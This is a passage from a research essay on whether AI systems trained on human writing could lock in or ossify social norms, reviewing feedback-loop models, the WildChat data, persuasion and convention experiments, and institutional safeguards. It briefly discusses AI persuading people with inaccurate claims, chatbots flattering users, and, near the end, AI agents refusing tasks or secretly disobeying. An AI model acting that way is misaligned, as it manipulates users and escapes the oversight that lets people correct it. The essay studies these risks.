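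The theorem also applies to groups without an AI system. Three friends who trust one another as much as themselves would lock in, because each would get back 2 units for every unit she shared. Real friends change their minds, so people presumably notice some of the repetition that the model assumes they miss.

A locked-in belief may also be only slightly wrong, because the theorem doesn't establish how large the error is. The earliest evidence dominates, so the error depends on how good that evidence was. If 100 people's first observations are each off by about 10, with unrelated errors, their average will typically be off by only about 1. The error would be much larger if they had all read the same misleading article.

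Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but in their model it lasts only while trust stays high. If people lost enough trust to bring the product down to 0.5, the weight of the old evidence would halve with each round trip, and about 30 trips would undo even a billionfold increase. But people who feel certain, and who hear the AI system agree with them, have little reason to trust it less.

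### Norms have no fixed truth to find

The quantity μ stays the same whatever anyone believes about it, which makes sense for lost sleep but not for the norm about whether colleagues may send messages at night. On Bicchieri's account, a norm consists largely of what people expect others to do and to demand. If employees wrongly believed that their colleagues objected to night messages, and began objecting for that reason, the belief would become true.

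For norms, the main risk in the model is therefore the extra weight given to early opinions. Suppose employees' experience at first suggests that the right policy is 40, on a scale from 0 (never message at night) to 100 (message whenever convenient). The company then hires people in other time zones, and new experience points to 70. Below the threshold, the shared view would gradually move toward 70, but above it the view would stay near 40 even as more and more employees had private reasons to want something else. The norm would then have ossified without anyone making a factual mistake. This example goes beyond the paper, which keeps μ fixed, but the arithmetic is the same.

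An AI system can also shift a norm by describing it accurately. Suppose 60% of employees disapprove of sending messages at night, and a chatbot correctly tells this to anyone who asks. If a quarter of the others then come to disapprove, the share rises to 70%. If this happens again each time the chatbot gives the latest figure, the share reaches about 83% after two more rounds. Newspapers and opinion polls can have this effect too, but a chatbot can tell each employee just as she is deciding whether to send a message.

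Not all of this convergence would be bad. If everyone at a company comes to agree that managers shouldn't shout at interns, the company loses some diversity of opinion, but few people would regret that. Qiu and colleagues have worse cases in mind, such as a society that converges on racism and then can't reconsider.

### Simulated people and a simulated expert

The mathematical model treats beliefs as numbers. Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to see whether opinions in ordinary language would behave similarly. The simulated people discussed four topics from an internet forum where users invite others to change their minds. One topic was whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after a second cancer diagnosis.

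In each round, the simulated people consulted an authority they believed to be an expert, then revised their opinions. The authority was the same language model, and it had no information about the topic beyond the group's own opinions. Another model placed the revised opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group ended up close to 0.1 or 0.9. On the question about Ginsburg, opinions started divided, with an average near 0.5, but after 200 rounds nearly everyone was around 0.9.

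Some of this convergence probably came from the instructions. The researchers told the authority to choose one of the group's existing opinions, and told the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex. These rules discourage compromise and favor the extremes. The simulated people also received no new facts, so the experiment couldn't show whether a settled opinion would resist good evidence. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to address this limitation.

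Language models may also be poor substitutes for people in simulations of opinion change. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics before and after they read Reddit comments, then had six language models imitate each person. None reproduced people's starting views, and when the models started from views they had generated themselves, none changed those views as people did. Qiu and colleagues avoided the first problem by taking starting opinions from real forum posts, but after one round their simulation ran entirely on what the model had written.

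### A year of real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models over about a year. They removed conversations that seemed automated and had a language model list the concepts in the rest. They arranged the concepts in a tree, with similar ones on the same branch, and focused on the 2.5% most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

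Their main measure of diversity takes two random concepts from people's messages and finds the smallest branch that contains both. The score is 1 if the concepts are always unrelated and 0 if they are always identical. In a tree of a million concepts, the score would be 0.5 if each pair shared a branch of 1,000.

If talking to AI narrows people's ideas, the diversity of concepts in their conversations should fall over time. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Among concepts related to values, it fell for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, or discovered more uses for AI. They don't think the first explanation accounts for such a large difference on values.

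Their second test examined the feedback loop more directly. If new versions of a model learn from people whom earlier versions influenced, diversity should start falling faster when a new version arrives. The researchers could study three dates when the site switched versions, and the trend in their main measure of diversity turned downward each time. For the last switch, most of the alternative measures showed no clear change, and one suggested a possible increase.

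The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six measures fell with each new version, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. One of those two measures, topic entropy, tracks how evenly a person's messages are spread across topics. It fell by about 0.106 per version, which is like going from 100 equally common topics to between 90 and 93, depending on the base of the logarithm.

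These results are compatible with the loop, but they have other possible explanations. A new version may write better code or refuse more requests, so people may use it for different things. That would change what they type even if the new version had learned nothing from earlier users. The measure also tracks subjects rather than opinions. Two people who argue opposite sides of the death penalty mention much the same concepts, so the diversity of subjects could fall while disagreement increased. Qiu and colleagues describe the findings as early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

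### How far AI moves opinions, and for how long

Experiments give much better evidence that AI can influence people at all. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) review several writing experiments in *Technohybridism*. In one, by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about a debated question with help from a language model that favored one side. The help changed both the arguments they made and the opinions they reported afterwards. Another found that AI suggestions pushed Indian participants toward Western styles of writing. Most research of this kind measures effects within a single session.

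The strongest evidence on deliberate persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In its main experiments, people in the UK rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. AI moved opinions about 14 points more than a neutral chat did. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for hours and could earn cash bonuses, moved them about 8 points more than a neutral chat, and professional canvassers about 7.

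AI's persuasive advantage came mainly from how much information it could supply. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a human's typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. If the same were true of arguments about norms, opinion would tend to move toward whichever side an AI system could make the most claims for, whether or not they were true.

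These experiments were about policies, but Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which AI changed people's moral stance. Chatbots that flattered people also made them more certain that they were right in personal conflicts.

The effects fade, however. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study rated the same policies again. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, AI had raised more than three times as much for charity as canvassers did. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

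Fading would make lock-in much less likely if people rarely talked to AI. Suppose only 15% of an AI system's influence lasts until developers train the next version. In the earlier example of 100 people and a product of 2, the users' effective trust falls from 0.1 to 0.015 and the product falls to 0.3, well below the threshold.

But many people use chatbots regularly. Suppose an ordinary conversation moves someone by just 1 point, and the effect fades at a steady rate that leaves 15% after ten months. With one such conversation a month, the total shift levels off at about 5 points. Posted text can also outlast a shift in opinion. Someone may post a chatbot's argument and later forget it, but a developer can still train a model on the post.

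The persuasion experiments also differ from everyday use because the researchers told the AI system which position to argue for, whereas an AI system that defers to norms would have no such assignment. If companies and campaigns use AI to argue for opposing positions, people may change their minds often without coming to agree. A whole population would move in one direction only if most of the systems people used leaned the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could cause this by deciding which positions their models will and won't argue for.

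### Conduct between people

Norms also depend on how people treat one another, which AI can affect without offering an opinion. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe an experiment by Shirado and colleagues in which pairs of people had to coordinate while remotely driving robotic vehicles. Some had automatic help with braking or steering. The researchers tracked who gave way to whom over many rounds, including rounds after they had switched the help off, and found that the help affected reciprocity between the drivers in ways that a test of immediate performance would have missed.

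People may respond differently once they know they are dealing with a machine. In another experiment that Yasseri and colleagues describe, people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner, who was sometimes a bot. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people learned they were bots. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labeling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. So people might give less weight to a machine's behavior as a guide to how they should act, yet still accept its arguments.

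### Conventions that no single agent prefers

AI agents will often interact with each other, and they can develop conventions that nobody gave them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put 24 copies of a language model in a group and repeatedly paired them at random. Each agent chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if its partner chose the same letter and losing 50 otherwise. The agents remembered only their last five rounds and didn't know they belonged to a group.

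With all four language models the researchers tested, the whole group settled on a single letter, and with three of them this took about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. The agents chose some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference.

The researchers traced this bias in a game with only two letters, Q and M. On its first turn, an agent based on the model Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, not statistically different from chance. The bias appeared after agents had failed to match their partners twice. An agent that had played M and then Q, while its partners played Q and then M, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third turn, agents were choosing M slightly more often overall, and the pressure to match then drew the rest of the group toward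 it.

A developer who tested one agent at a time would therefore miss the bias. The same could happen with conventions that affect people. For example, AI purchasing agents from many companies might come to treat payment after 60 days as normal, even though each showed no preference between 30 and 60 days when tested alone. A small supplier would then have to wait 60 days for her money because of a custom that no person chose.

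Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a different letter, to see how many it would take to change an established convention. In the human experiment on naming faces, it took about a quarter of the group. With AI agents, it took between about 2% (one agent in a group of 48) and 67%, depending on the language model and on which letter the group already used. If those shares held in a market of 1,000 purchasing agents, someone who wanted to change the payment custom might need to control anywhere from 20 to 670 of them.

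The agents in each group were copies of one model, and nothing depended on which letter the group settled on. No people took part, and Ashery and colleagues leave mixed groups of people and AI agents to future research. Their agents also had no way to disapprove of one another. An agent that chose the wrong letter lost points, but so did its partner. The groups developed a convention, meaning a shared habit that helps everyone coordinate, which is less than a norm in the sense used here.

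### When a habit has become a norm

Hart distinguishes a rule from a habit by whether people criticize those who depart from it. Liapis and Panagopoulos offer three signs that phrasing that spread from AI has become a norm. First, people correct others who depart from it. Second, they expect others to use it and believe that others expect the same of them. Third, someone writes it into an official document, such as a style guide, template or grading scheme.

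Suppose chatbots often advise employees to begin late messages with "No need to reply tonight," and half of a company's staff start doing so. This is only a habit at first, but it can become a norm even if nobody knows where the phrase came from. That starts to happen when a manager tells a new employee that she should have included the phrase, or when colleagues think a late message without it is rude. If the company then requires the phrase in its staff handbook, employees who have never used a chatbot will have to use it too.

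So far, researchers have mostly shown changes in vocabulary. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an estimate that language models helped write at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. They also cite a preprint by Yakura and colleagues, which reports that words typical of chatbots have become more common in unscripted speech since ChatGPT's release. Evidence that AI changes the arguments people make comes mainly from short experiments. Liapis and Panagopoulos know of no evidence that AI has changed the basic distinctions people draw, and no systematic evidence for any of their three signs.

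People sometimes start avoiding a word once they associate it with AI. Researchers used "delve" less in their abstracts after it became known as a word ChatGPT often uses. If editors began cutting the word and authors came to expect that, AI would have helped create a norm against using it.

Counting phrases can show change, but not that AI is keeping a norm in place. If chatbots recommend the manners people would have followed anyway, phrase frequencies stay the same while people do less to pass those manners on. Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that researchers could detect this only by finding out which messages AI had helped to write. This is difficult because people repeat what they have read. When an employee uses a chatbot's phrase in her own email, her colleagues take it as her view. A developer who later collects the email as human writing would make the same mistake, and the next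 model would be trained on an earlier model's advice as if it were independent evidence of what people think.

### Has anyone shown the whole loop?

Several parts of the loop are well established. Developers train AI systems on human writing, AI can change what people write and believe, and some of the resulting text ends up in published documents that later systems could learn from. Hackenburg and colleagues also showed that a small part of AI's effect on opinions can last for months.

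Nobody has shown that a new model learned a moral opinion from people whom an earlier model had influenced, and then pushed people further in the same direction. The WildChat study is the closest attempt, but it couldn't separate this process from everything else that changed between versions. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), published a year later, still says that the full loop, in which people's increasingly similar output trains the systems that made it similar, "remains unstudied".

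A direct test would need to control what each new model learns. Researchers could give 100 online communities a chatbot and retrain it every few months. In half of the communities, chosen at random, they would use the members' latest conversations. In the other half, they would retrain it just as often, but on conversations from before the chatbot arrived. If the feedback loop matters, opinions should narrow more in the first half, and the gap should grow with each round of retraining. If opinions narrowed equally in both, the chatbot would be influencing people, but the loop would not be adding to its effect.

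Qiu and colleagues think that AI companies are best placed to run randomized experiments, because they have the users and the data. Outside researchers could run smaller experiments with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, but they couldn't control what the company's next model learned. Both would also need to record whether participants had begun to correct one another, since measuring opinions alone wouldn't show whether any norm had changed.

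## What would let AI systems follow norms while people go on making them?

Developers and institutions can try to protect the people who make norms without waiting for such experiments. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, though most have not been put into practice. Some would give AI agents a better source to consult than old text, and others would leave part of the judging to people.

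### A body that answers agents' questions

Researchers including Gillian Hadfield propose new bodies called Model Specification Institutions, which would tell AI agents how a community classifies conduct. Citizen juries, expert panels and similar groups would write a document setting out the community's standards in general terms, and would decide cases under it. Developers could train agents on a dataset of example cases, and agents could query an online service while they worked. AI companies have consulted the public about their models' guidelines, but they chose the participants themselves. Under the proposal, a democratic procedure would determine who takes part, much as the law determines how courts choose jurors.

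Suppose the retailers' trade association runs such an institution, and its document commits members' agents to ignoring political pressure. A purchasing agent gets the official's message about a supplier. If the complaint is that the supplier opposed the official's re-election, the agent can work out from the document alone that it should ignore the message. If the complaint is about unfair labor practices, the agent also needs to know whether a court has found any, which it could learn from a state-run service. If the complaint is that the supplier insulted a wealthy resident, the answer depends on whether members see the insult as a breach of civility or the complaint as a favor to the resident. The agent sends that question to the association's service, which either puts it to a human jury or predicts what a jury would decide.

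This design mainly guards against norms freezing. When a jury changes its answer, every agent that uses the service can switch the same day. The design also gives custom a formal procedure for change, which an agent can look up. But a custom with an official text becomes more like a law, and retailers who once changed it by ignoring it would have to persuade the association instead.

The association would also have little reason to consider people outside it. Suppliers have no vote, so members could decide that 90 days is a reasonable time to pay a court judgment won by a small supplier, and every member's agent would then take 90 days. Retailers could choose not to join, and a city or state could set up its own institution for matters it didn't want to leave to private groups.

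The agents would probably get most of their answers from predictions. Suppose they ask 500,000 questions a year, a jury costs $600 per question, and the association can spend $300,000. Juries then answer 500 questions, or one in a thousand. Courts also decide only a small share of disputes, so this isn't necessarily a problem. But if the predictions match 95% of the juries' verdicts, some members will suggest paying for 50 juries instead of 500. The predictions would then rely increasingly on old verdicts, with few new ones to show that members had changed their minds. Hadfield and her co-authors want juries to keep deciding real cases so that the predictions stay accurate, but they don't say how many.

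A jury also affects the people on it. Twelve retailers who argue for an hour about the insulted resident learn what each other will tolerate, and may be more willing to object when a competitor does someone a favor. A prediction might give the agent the same answer, but it wouldn't have this effect on the retailers. The proposal is a research agenda, and Hadfield and her co-authors describe no working example.

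### How many decisions people need to keep

Courts could reserve certain cases for human judges, such as those that raise a new legal question or could result in someone losing their home. Judges would then get practice with difficult cases and keep setting precedents. However, a program used to pick out these cases may overlook unusual ones.

A random sample avoids that problem. Suppose an AI system decides a region's eviction cases, and human judges also decide a random sample of them without seeing its verdicts. At first the judges disagree with the system 10% of the time, which is unsurprising because judges also disagree with each other. If people's views later change and the system's verdicts don't, disagreement will rise.

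With a sample of 250 cases, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 2 percentage points in either direction. If the court investigates whenever the rate exceeds about 13%, it will have a false alarm in roughly one year in 20. If true disagreement has risen to 15%, the court has about an 80% chance of noticing within a year. Smaller changes require far more decisions:

| True disagreement rises from 10% to | Human decisions needed per year |
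|---|---|
| 20% | about 70 |
| 15% | about 250 |
| 12% | about 1,500 |
| 11% | about 5,700 |

These numbers hardly depend on how many cases the system decides. A system with a million cases a year needs about 250, as does one with 10,000. At four hours each, 250 decisions take 1,000 hours, which is less than one judge's working year. Keeping judges in practice could take more cases. If ten judges share the 250, each decides only 25 a year unaided, which may be too few to maintain the skill.

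Sampling works badly when views change about only one unusual kind of case. Suppose judges become more sympathetic to tenants who paid late because they were in the hospital, and these tenants make up 1% of cases. Even if the judges came to disagree with the system about all of these cases, overall disagreement would rise by at most one percentage point. A sample of 250 would include only two or three such tenants. A guaranteed appeal would help, because the tenant knows why she paid late.

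An appeal is useful only if the reviewer might reach a different answer. Markou argues that running the same model again is just a loop, and proposes a "right to a second system", a review by a different system run by a different body. Suppose 40 people appeal after the first model wrongly ruled against them. The same model would probably repeat all 40 mistakes, while an independent reviewer who is wrong one time in ten would correct about 36. Markou accepts that a second system would be more expensive. The proposal would fail if the second system had learned from the first one's decisions. The American Arbitration Association already has a person review its AI arbitrator's decisions, but someone who starts from the AI's answer is less independent than a judge who hasn't seen it.

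### Slowing automated systems down on purpose

Markou would also slow automated systems down. He uses the term "structured friction" for the time, reasons and openings for argument that legal procedure places between an event and its consequences. He thinks people need that time to interpret, dispute and revise rules. He therefore thinks defenders of slow procedures concede too much when they say, as they usually do, that legitimacy makes up for the delay.

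A welfare agency's software could flag a possible overpayment, confirm it, and stop the next payment, all within seconds. Markou would separate these steps, have a responsible person act at each one, and require a review period before enforcement. The software's result could prompt an official to give reasons but couldn't replace those reasons. Claimants could describe their situation in their own words, because a form may have no box for a relevant fact.

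Waiting can cost the agency money, however. Suppose that each month the software flags 1,000 people who receive $500 a month, and it is right about 900 of them. If the agency stops payments at once, 100 people wrongly lose $500 each. If it waits a month, it pays $450,000 to people who weren't entitled to it and has to try to recover the money. Markou agrees that speed is sometimes justified, but he wants officials to have to argue for it. A waiting period also does little for people who never respond, such as most defendants in American debt cases. Requiring an official to look at the case helps them more.

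Markou's larger concern is that automation moves discretion to the people who choose the data, set the thresholds and define the exceptions, where courts can't easily reach it. He denies that automation reduces discretion. He wants the public to be able to challenge those choices as well as individual results, through a channel that the system's operator doesn't control. Otherwise, he expects something like the lock-in that Crootof described.

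Courts have sometimes heard challenges of this kind. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges could use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. The court allowed it, but Markou counts the case as evidence of useful friction because the court had to answer the challenge and critics could then dispute its answer. He presents his principles as constraints on future design and doesn't report testing them together.

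### Obeying a rule while helping people object to it

AI agents could also make objections easier to raise. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) say that when a law requires an AI system to leave something out, as the European Union's "right to be forgotten" can, the system should comply in the narrowest lawful way and tell the user that a legal requirement affected the answer. If the law forbids even that notice, the developer should publish a general description of the legal limits on its system. If a law requires the system to make false statements, they say it should decline to discuss the topic where possible.

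Kazeev and Phan are concerned with honesty, but a similar approach could help norms change. An AI dog-walking service could leash a dog in an empty forest, tell the owner that the law required it, and offer to help her petition for an exception. In the earlier calculation, AI agents obeyed a rule on about 9,000 occasions a year when people would once have broken it, which cut court challenges from ten a year to one. If one in a thousand of those occasions led an owner to bring a challenge, the total would return to ten. But a court might refuse to hear someone who had obeyed the rule and suffered no real loss, so legislators might have to create a procedure for such challenges.

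If an agent makes 200 decisions a day and notifies its owner when it has doubts about one, doubts about 5% of them would mean ten notices a day, and the owner would probably stop reading them. A monthly list of the rules that caused the most trouble would work better. Courts already struggling with AI-drafted complaints would also need a way to combine identical objections.

An agent that told millions of owners a rule was pointless would in effect be campaigning against it, and experiments have found AI to be very persuasive. It would be safer for the agent to report what the rule required and what the owner lost by following it, and to give equal help to people who wanted to defend the rule. An agent also can't report a dispute it hasn't noticed, and the models in the simulated café learned little from seeing others go unpunished. Chatbots already help people draft complaints, but it isn't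 yet known whether agents can reliably tell a disputed norm from a settled one.

### Building up rules case by case

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) draws on how judges give a vague word such as "fair" its meaning, one decision at a time. Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles, leaves the model to interpret them. Training on decided cases is more concrete, but any two cases are alike in countless ways, so the model may learn the wrong similarity.

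Caputo would combine the two methods. Members of the public would choose principles, and a language model would generate borderline cases for each one. The participants would decide the cases and explain their reasons, and the results would guide the model in later cases. Some cases would go to people who had chosen different principles. If they decided a case the same way anyway, they would have what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on an outcome but not on the deeper reason for it.

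In the supplier case, one juror might object to politicians punishing opponents, another might only want low prices, and a third might fear that her own supplier will be next. All three would want the agent to ignore the message about the re-election. They might disagree about a supplier that had broken labor law, which would be a sign that the institution needed more cases of that kind.

Majority votes could still harm minorities. When Anthropic asked members of the public to help write principles for a model, it kept the statements that a majority supported and left out minority views. Caputo, following the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, wants higher principles to limit majority opinion when basic rights are at stake, but he says it isn't clear how to make a model give those principles priority.

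Generated cases may also be a poor substitute for real disputes, because nobody has a stake in the outcome of an invented case. A tenant facing eviction has a strong reason to look for facts that make her case different and to appeal if she loses.

Old decisions could also remain in the training data, as with any retrained model. An institution could reduce this problem by keeping its decisions in a list that agents consult and deleting any that a later panel overrules. Caputo says researchers still need experiments to learn which of his ideas would work.

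### Following aspirations instead of prevailing norms

Kazeev and Phan question whether AI systems should follow prevailing norms. They would train AI to be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Local values could affect its style and its advice on real trade-offs, such as economic growth versus conservation, but could not override those limits. They think people want this from AI on reflection, even though users often reward flattery in the moment.

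Common practice can be bad. In one survey, about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said it was common to get a job through personal connections. In another, 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. An AI agent that adapted to local practice would help its users get jobs and services in these ways.

However, these answers describe what people do, and a norm depends on what they condemn. A man who gets a job through his cousin may still think the practice is wrong, so an agent that understood the norm might refuse to help him. Their stronger evidence is that fewer than half of the respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe on duty is never justifiable.

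Kazeev and Phan's limits may also permit some of what they want to exclude. They object to AI that endorses hitting children, but hitting them at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, and an AI system could discuss it accurately and honestly. The competence limit might rule out endorsing it because it harms children. But Kazeev and Phan say the user's goal determines what counts as a good outcome, and a parent's goal may be obedience.

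They would publish each version of the limits with reasons and let affected communities challenge it. They see no need for a new institution, since benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already do much of this work. This approach would protect people from corrupt local customs better than deference would, but specialists would do most of the daily work of setting standards.

### Improving institutions along with AI

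*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems can't reliably serve people while the institutions around them pursue other goals. A social media user wants meaningful connection, but the software measures engagement, the company counts daily users, and investors look at revenue. The chatbot that tells a man he needn't apologize to his friend may be doing what its company rewards. One remedy the paper suggests is an intermediary that would bargain on behalf of thousands of users and pay the company according to how much the chatbot improved their lives.

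They also want to record the reasons behind people's values, along with their preferences. In one study they describe, a language model interviewed people about questions such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants began by citing the Bible, but on reflection cared about whether she could talk to mentors she trusted. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value didn't win.

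That is better evidence than most of these proposals have, but it is limited. The interviewer was an AI system, so it may have influenced the values it recorded. People may also be less willing to accept a result that binds them for years. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as mostly theoretical so far, with few implementations.

They also consider how democratic regulators could keep up with fast AI systems. One idea is an AI representative that uses voters' past preferences to predict what they would approve. They object that it would lack accountability and assume that preferences don't change. They prefer representatives that reason from people's recorded values and publish their justifications. But recorded values can also go out of date, and publishing a justification doesn't let voters remove the representative. This kind of representative would need regular checks against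 new human decisions, as predicted jury verdicts would.

### Does discretion give AI systems power over norms?

An AI system that is allowed to depart from norms it considers bad has some power over those norms, and that power grows as more people rely on the system. Suppose a town has 1,000 good norms, and each person wrongly rejects 1% of them. If people reject different norms, each norm loses about 1% of its followers. But if agents running on one model do most of the town's business and reject 1% of the norms, they all reject the same ten, and those ten could all collapse.

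Discretion can't be eliminated, because norms are vague and someone has to apply them to new facts. If the agent has none, the discretion passes to whoever wrote its instructions. The practical question is therefore what an agent may do when it has doubts. If it asks a jury or reports a problem to its owner, people still decide. Refusing to take part gives it much more power. If agents handle 90% of a city's deliveries, their refusal to carry something can work almost like a ban. Secret disobedience is even worse, because nobody gets the chance to correct a mistake.

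A cautious arrangement would let agents ask and report freely, but refuse only on grounds from a short public list that people can amend. The drawback is that agents would carry out some unjust laws while people argued about them, such as collecting a tax that unfairly burdened a minority, unless the list covered it. Even an agent that only asks questions has some influence, because it chooses which ones reach a jury. Randomly sampling cases for people to review, including those the agent thought were easy, would limit that influence.

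### Signs that an institution could track

None of these safeguards would guarantee that people kept making norms, so institutions would need to watch for signs of decline. Courts, trade associations and similar bodies could measure most of the following signs every year.

| Problem | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | Cases that each judge or member decides without AI | The number keeps falling |
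| Erosion | Quality of decisions on test cases with AI switched off | Regular AI users do worse than others |
| Erosion | Attendance, voting and jury service | Participation falls while compliance stays high |
| Erosion | Share of people who would refuse to deal with someone who ignored a ruling | The share falls |
| Ossification | Disagreement between AI and human verdicts in a random sample | The rate passes the alarm level |
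| Ossification | Human and AI verdicts on the same old cases each year | People's verdicts change and the AI's don't |
| Ossification | New exceptions and repealed rules | They become rarer while complaints continue |
| Ossification | Challenges from people with little money | Their share of all challenges falls |

Any one of these measures could mislead. People might bring fewer challenges because they are content with the rules, so the institution should also ask them whether they are. Judges might disagree with an AI system less often because the system has improved, or because they have started to copy it. Copying is the more likely explanation if the judges also do worse with the AI switched off.

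Repeating old cases would help separate a change in people's views from a change in the mix of cases. Suppose a court gives the same 100 eviction cases each year to its AI system and to a new panel of people who don't use the system. In the first year, the panel would evict 70 tenants and the system 72. Five years later, the panel would evict 50 and the system 71. People have become more lenient, but the system's decisions have barely changed. The court could also measure how long the system's decisions take to match the panel's after someone changes its instructions.

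The trade association in the opening example would need to watch attendance more than compliance. If attendance at its meetings fell from 200 people to 40 over five years, that would be a warning even if 99% of purchases still followed its rule.

Institutions should start measuring people's performance before introducing AI. The Polish clinics could detect that doctors were finding fewer growths without the software only because the clinics had records from before it arrived. A court that automated first would have no such records, and it might later struggle to find judges who had never used the system for comparison.
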